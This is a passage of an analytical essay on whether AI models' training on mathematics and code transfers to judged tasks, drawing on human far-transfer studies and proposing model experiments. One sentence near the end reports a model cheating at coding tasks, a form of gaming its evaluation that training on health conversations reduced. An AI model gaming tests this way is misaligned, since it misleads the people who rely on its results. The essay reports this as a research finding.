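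A hypothetical example shows how the lag and chasm readings differ. Suppose models have a 40-hour horizon on checkable tasks, which doubles every 3.6 months, and a four-hour horizon on judged tasks. The judged horizon would also double every 3.6 months under the lag reading, but would take longer under the chasm reading, say 7.2 months.

| | Checkable tasks | Judged tasks, lag | Judged tasks, chasm |
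|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| In one year | 400 hours | 40 hours | 13 hours |
| In two years | 4,100 hours | 410 hours | 40 hours |

With a lag, judged tasks stay about a year behind checkable ones. With a chasm, the delay grows from one year to two, and the ratio between the horizons grows from 10 to 100. The difference between the horizons in hours grows in both cases, and even with a constant lag it rises from 36 hours to about 360 in the first year. The delay is therefore a better way to distinguish the two readings than the difference in hours, which can't separate them.

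Percentages have the opposite problem, because once a model passes nearly all the tests, its score on checkable work can't rise much further, and any progress on judged work will appear to close the gap. A fairer comparison would follow successive models on tasks hard enough that none comes close to a perfect score, and have people and programs grade the same solutions. If the lag reading is right, the share of solutions fit to merge will follow the share passing the tests after a steady delay. If the delay keeps lengthening, or the share fit to merge levels off while test scores keep rising, the chasm reading is more likely to be right.

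The existing results count against the strongest version of the chasm reading, in which judged work hardly improves. Opus 5.5's evaluation designs were better than those of a year earlier, and agents now complete far more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than they did in late 2025. Neither result gives a growth rate to compare with METR's 3.6 months, so judged work could be improving quickly and still be falling further behind checkable work.

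Even a steady lag between checkable and judged tasks wouldn't show that practice at mathematics and code had improved judgment, because companies may have rewarded judged work directly in training they haven't disclosed. METR suggests that the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if judge models can supply useful rewards for messier tasks. In November 2026, models still graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, so judge models may not yet be good enough to supply those rewards, at least in philosophy.

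## What studies of human learning show about far transfer

The idea that practice in an abstract subject improves reasoning in general is called formal discipline. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, trace it to Plato, who thought that arithmetic made even slow people quicker at everything else. Roman thinkers added grammar, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek, which stayed in the European curriculum for hundreds of years.

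Psychologists turned against the idea of far transfer around 1900. Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested six people on one task, trained them on a related one, and then retested them on the first. In another part of the work, they had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*. They concluded that practice carried over only where two tasks had identical elements, and that it could even make people worse at a similar task. If they were right, learning Latin helps with French because the two languages share words and grammar, but it does little to help someone argue about rent.

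The old idea survived outside psychology. In 1982 a newspaper article recommended Latin and Greek because students who took them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Lehman and colleagues point out that such students were probably more able to begin with, and that schools offering Latin tend to have higher standards. Similarly, in Ilya Sutskever's story of two student programmers, the one who does well after 100 hours of practice probably had more talent from the start, so the story is as much about selection as about transfer.

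### How far is far?

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that a century of research had settled little because psychologists used "far transfer" to mean very different things. The paper describes nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what people carry over: the skill itself, the change in performance that researchers look for, and how much people have to remember without a prompt. The other six concern the setting. Here is how those six might apply to a student who learns in a statistics class that small samples are unreliable.

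| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Another statistics problem | Judging a landlord from two reviews |
| Place | The same classroom | At home |
| Time | The next day | Two years later |
| Purpose | To get a grade | To decide where to live |
| Company | Alone, as in the exam | With an impatient roommate |
| Format | A written question | A conversation |

A study can test transfer that is far on one dimension and near on the rest, so Barnett and Ceci consider it a mistake to estimate a single figure for far transfer. The averages below are still useful for comparing experimental designs, but they don't measure a single well-defined quantity.

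### Control groups that also do something

Studies of training use different tests, so researchers convert their results to effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{trained group's average} - \text{control group's average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

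IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so an effect size of 0.5 would be a gain of 7.5 points. The average trained person would then score higher than about 69% of the control group. With an effect size of 0.1, the gain would be 1.5 points, and the average trained person would score higher than about 54% of the control group.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined studies of children who learned chess or music, or who practised tasks that exercise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The overall effects were small to moderate: 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. But some studies had a passive control group, which did nothing special, and others had an active one, which did a different new activity. An active control group allows for the possibility that children try harder on a test because they have been doing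 something exciting or because they expect to improve.

| Training and outcome | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The far-transfer effects almost disappeared with active controls, while the near-transfer effect hardly changed, so active controls don't make every kind of training look useless. A small far-transfer benefit is still possible, since the margins of error extend up to 0.12 for music and 0.15 for working memory. There is less evidence on chess, because only one study had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

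Sala and Gobet also found that chess players scored half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. They conclude that able people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, because chess lessons don't reliably raise such scores. Results in other reviews vary a little more. *Training Willpower* covers 16 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier studies) of cognitive training. Ten found significant near transfer, and four found significant far transfer.

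### Learning mathematics and programming

Chess and music are fairly distant from what language models practise. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, tested the effect of studying mathematics, which John Locke had recommended as a way to make people "reasonable creatures". They followed students in England, aged about 16, through their first year of advanced courses. Forty-four were taking mathematics, and 38 were taking English literature without mathematics.

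The students judged 32 inferences of four kinds, all from abstract rules about letters and numbers. The same kinds of inference apply to a rule in a lease, such as "If the tenant pays late, there is a fee." The last column shows the effect size of the change in how often the mathematics students accepted each kind.

| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant paid late | There is a fee | Yes | +0.41 |
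| The tenant didn't pay late | There is no fee | No | −0.61 |
| There is a fee | The tenant paid late | No | −0.47 |
| There is no fee | The tenant didn't pay late | Yes | −0.45 |

The mathematics students got better at spotting two fallacies but also began to reject a valid inference. They increasingly treated an if-then rule as irrelevant unless its condition was met. The literature students showed no significant change on any of the four inferences.

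This is evidence of transfer, because the course didn't teach conditional logic. Only one of 929 questions in recent exams contained an explicit "if … then" sentence. Attridge and Inglis suggest that the change came from solving equations, where students work forward from an assumption to its consequences and rarely backward. That explanation fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements better than Locke's view. The mathematics students also gained no more than the literature students on a test of general reasoning with visual patterns, so the course seems to have changed a particular habit of inference. But the students had chosen their subjects, and the course might affect unwilling students differently.

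There is much more data on programming. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies with about 9,000 participants, who typically had around 20 hours of lessons. The effect on programming skills was 0.75, although only 13 studies measured it. The effect on all other skills was 0.47, which seems to contradict the pessimism about chess and music.

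The choice of control group accounts for much of that 0.47. The far-transfer effect was 0.64 when the control group had no special lessons and 0.15 when it had some other kind of instruction. About 70% of all the results came from comparisons of the first kind. Comparing programming with other instruction can understate its benefit, because the other lessons may teach some of the same skills. The 0.15 is therefore the better estimate of what programming adds beyond other teaching, while the 0.64 better estimates its effect compared with no special lessons.

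The benefit also varied by skill. Averaged over both kinds of control group, it was largest for creative thinking (0.73) and mathematics (0.57), smaller for reasoning (0.37) and achievement in other school subjects (0.28), and absent for literacy (−0.02). Some of the mathematics gain may be quite near transfer, because several studies taught children to draw shapes with a program and then tested them on geometry. Few studies measured literacy, but reading and writing are closer to a lawyer's or doctor's daily work than geometry is.

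### Training that did carry over

Lehman and colleagues thought psychologists had given up on formal discipline too early. They tested first-year graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested many of them two years later. Some questions were about everyday statistics. One question was why the leading baseball player has a batting average of about .450 after two weeks, when nobody has ever finished a season that high. The right answer is that a high average early in the season may be a fluke. Another was what would most undermine a mayor's claim that crime had fallen by 12% because of a good police chief. The best answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in similar cities nearby.

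| Field | Statistics and evidence | Conditional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Improved | Improved |
| Medicine | Improved | Improved |
| Law | No significant change | Improved |
| Chemistry | No change | No change |

General verbal reasoning improved slightly in every field, so the differences don't simply come from some students getting cleverer. Students in each field seem to have improved at the kind of reasoning they practised. Medical students constantly hear about unreliable tests and uncertain diagnoses. Law students practise with permissions and obligations, which work much like "if … then" rules. Chemistry in those years dealt mostly with causes that always produce the same effect.

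Only 18 chemistry students took the second test, but a comparison at another university supported the result. There, third-year chemistry students scored 34% on the statistical questions and first-years 29%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among students in the social branches of psychology, such as clinical and developmental, third-years scored 64% and first-years 41%. In the branches closer to natural science, third-years scored no better than first-years, although those branches teach the same statistical rules. Lehman and colleagues suspect that students in these branches had less practice applying the rules to everyday events. Each psychology group had only 8 to 17 students.

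This is the most encouraging human evidence about judgment, since the questions resemble decisions people face. It is less encouraging about mathematics and code, because chemistry did not improve any of the kinds of reasoning that the other fields improved. Chemistry is probably the most like mathematics and code of the four subjects, since it has definite answers and little uncertainty.

Ordinary schooling also seems to have broad effects. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined results for more than 600,000 people from three kinds of study designed to separate the effect of education from the tendency of able students to stay in school longer.

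| Comparison | Gain per extra year (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, allowing for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| People before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children just old enough and just too young to start school in a given year | 5.2 |

These gains equal effect sizes of about 0.08 to 0.35 for a whole year. The largest gain comes from children of about ten, and nobody had tested whether it lasts. It was also larger on tests of material taught in school (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). Even the smallest gain may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* argues that comparisons that adjust for an early test are seriously weakened if that test is imprecise, because the adjustment then removes only part of the advantage that future graduates already had.

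Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine whether schooling improves general ability or many separate skills, because most of the studies reported scores on individual tests. Either way, school lasts for years and covers many subjects, unlike chess lessons. The schooling evidence is therefore closer to Amodei's expectation of transfer from training on many kinds of tasks than to the claim that mathematics and code are enough.

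### Lessons for experiments on models

Most experiments that train a model on mathematics compare it with the untrained version, which is a passive control. Excitement about a new activity isn't a concern with models, as it is with people, but almost any training can help a base model give usable answers. In Li, Huang and colleagues' experiment, one example problem in the prompt helped about as much as training on 8,000 problems. An active control would be a copy of the model trained for just as long on other questions with checkable answers, such as history questions.

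Barnett and Ceci's dimensions suggest a better way to choose tests. Going from a mathematics contest to a conversation with a patient changes the subject, the purpose and the format all at once, so a failure could have many causes. Researchers could instead train a model on probability problems about colored balls and move away in steps:

1. The same calculation for a medical test, with all the numbers given.
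2. A case history that buries the numbers among irrelevant details.
3. A case in which the model has to ask for a missing number.
4. A conversation with a frightened patient who wants to know what the result means.

The step at which the improvement disappears would be more informative than an average over all four.

The human studies also suggest that training transfers better when it teaches a principle people use in many settings, such as distrust of small samples, and has them practise it on varied examples. The choice of principle matters. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a whole course in formal logic didn't help students check "if … then" rules, while a short lesson on how obligations work did. *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer, 2021) concludes that transfer from programming doesn't happen automatically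 and that teachers have to teach for it.

It is less clear how much variety the examples need. Results from the two groups of psychology students suggest that everyday examples are important, but in other experiments cited by Lehman and colleagues, statistical training in one subject helped just as much in quite different subjects. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same number of problems about small samples, with one set all from medicine and the other from medicine, sport, housing and crime. They should grade the models' decisions as well as their explanations, because Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, found that training people in statistics removed a bias only from their written justifications.

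*Rethinking transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) proposes an alternative to the usual tests of transfer, which is to measure whether earlier learning helps people learn a new subject faster. Few of the model experiments measure this. The closest is the medical training experiment in which the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 finished far behind an ordinary base model, whereas a good general education should make a new subject easier to learn.

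### Where the comparison with people fails

A child who starts chess lessons has read very little law or medicine, so any benefit in those fields would have to come from a general improvement in thinking. A base model has already been trained on a great deal of both, so practice at mathematics could raise its medical score by eliciting knowledge that the children in Sala and Gobet's studies mostly lacked. The near-zero effects of music and working memory training are therefore weak evidence that training in mathematics can't help models in other fields.

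Models also practice on far more problems than students do. Twenty hours of programming lessons can't show what would happen after many thousands of problems, and no school could run that experiment. Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can train identical copies on different subjects, whereas more able students may be more likely to choose mathematics.

The other big difference is that training can adjust connections throughout a model's network, including those it uses for conversation or law. Huan and colleagues' model got worse at following instructions after learning from another model's mathematics solutions, which a year of algebra doesn't normally do to a student, although layout may explain part of the drop. Training can also improve behavior on a task that seems to have little in common with the training material. For example, training on OpenAI's health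 conversations made a model less likely to cheat at coding. Someone applying Thorndike and Woodworth's rule to the subject matter alone would have predicted neither result.
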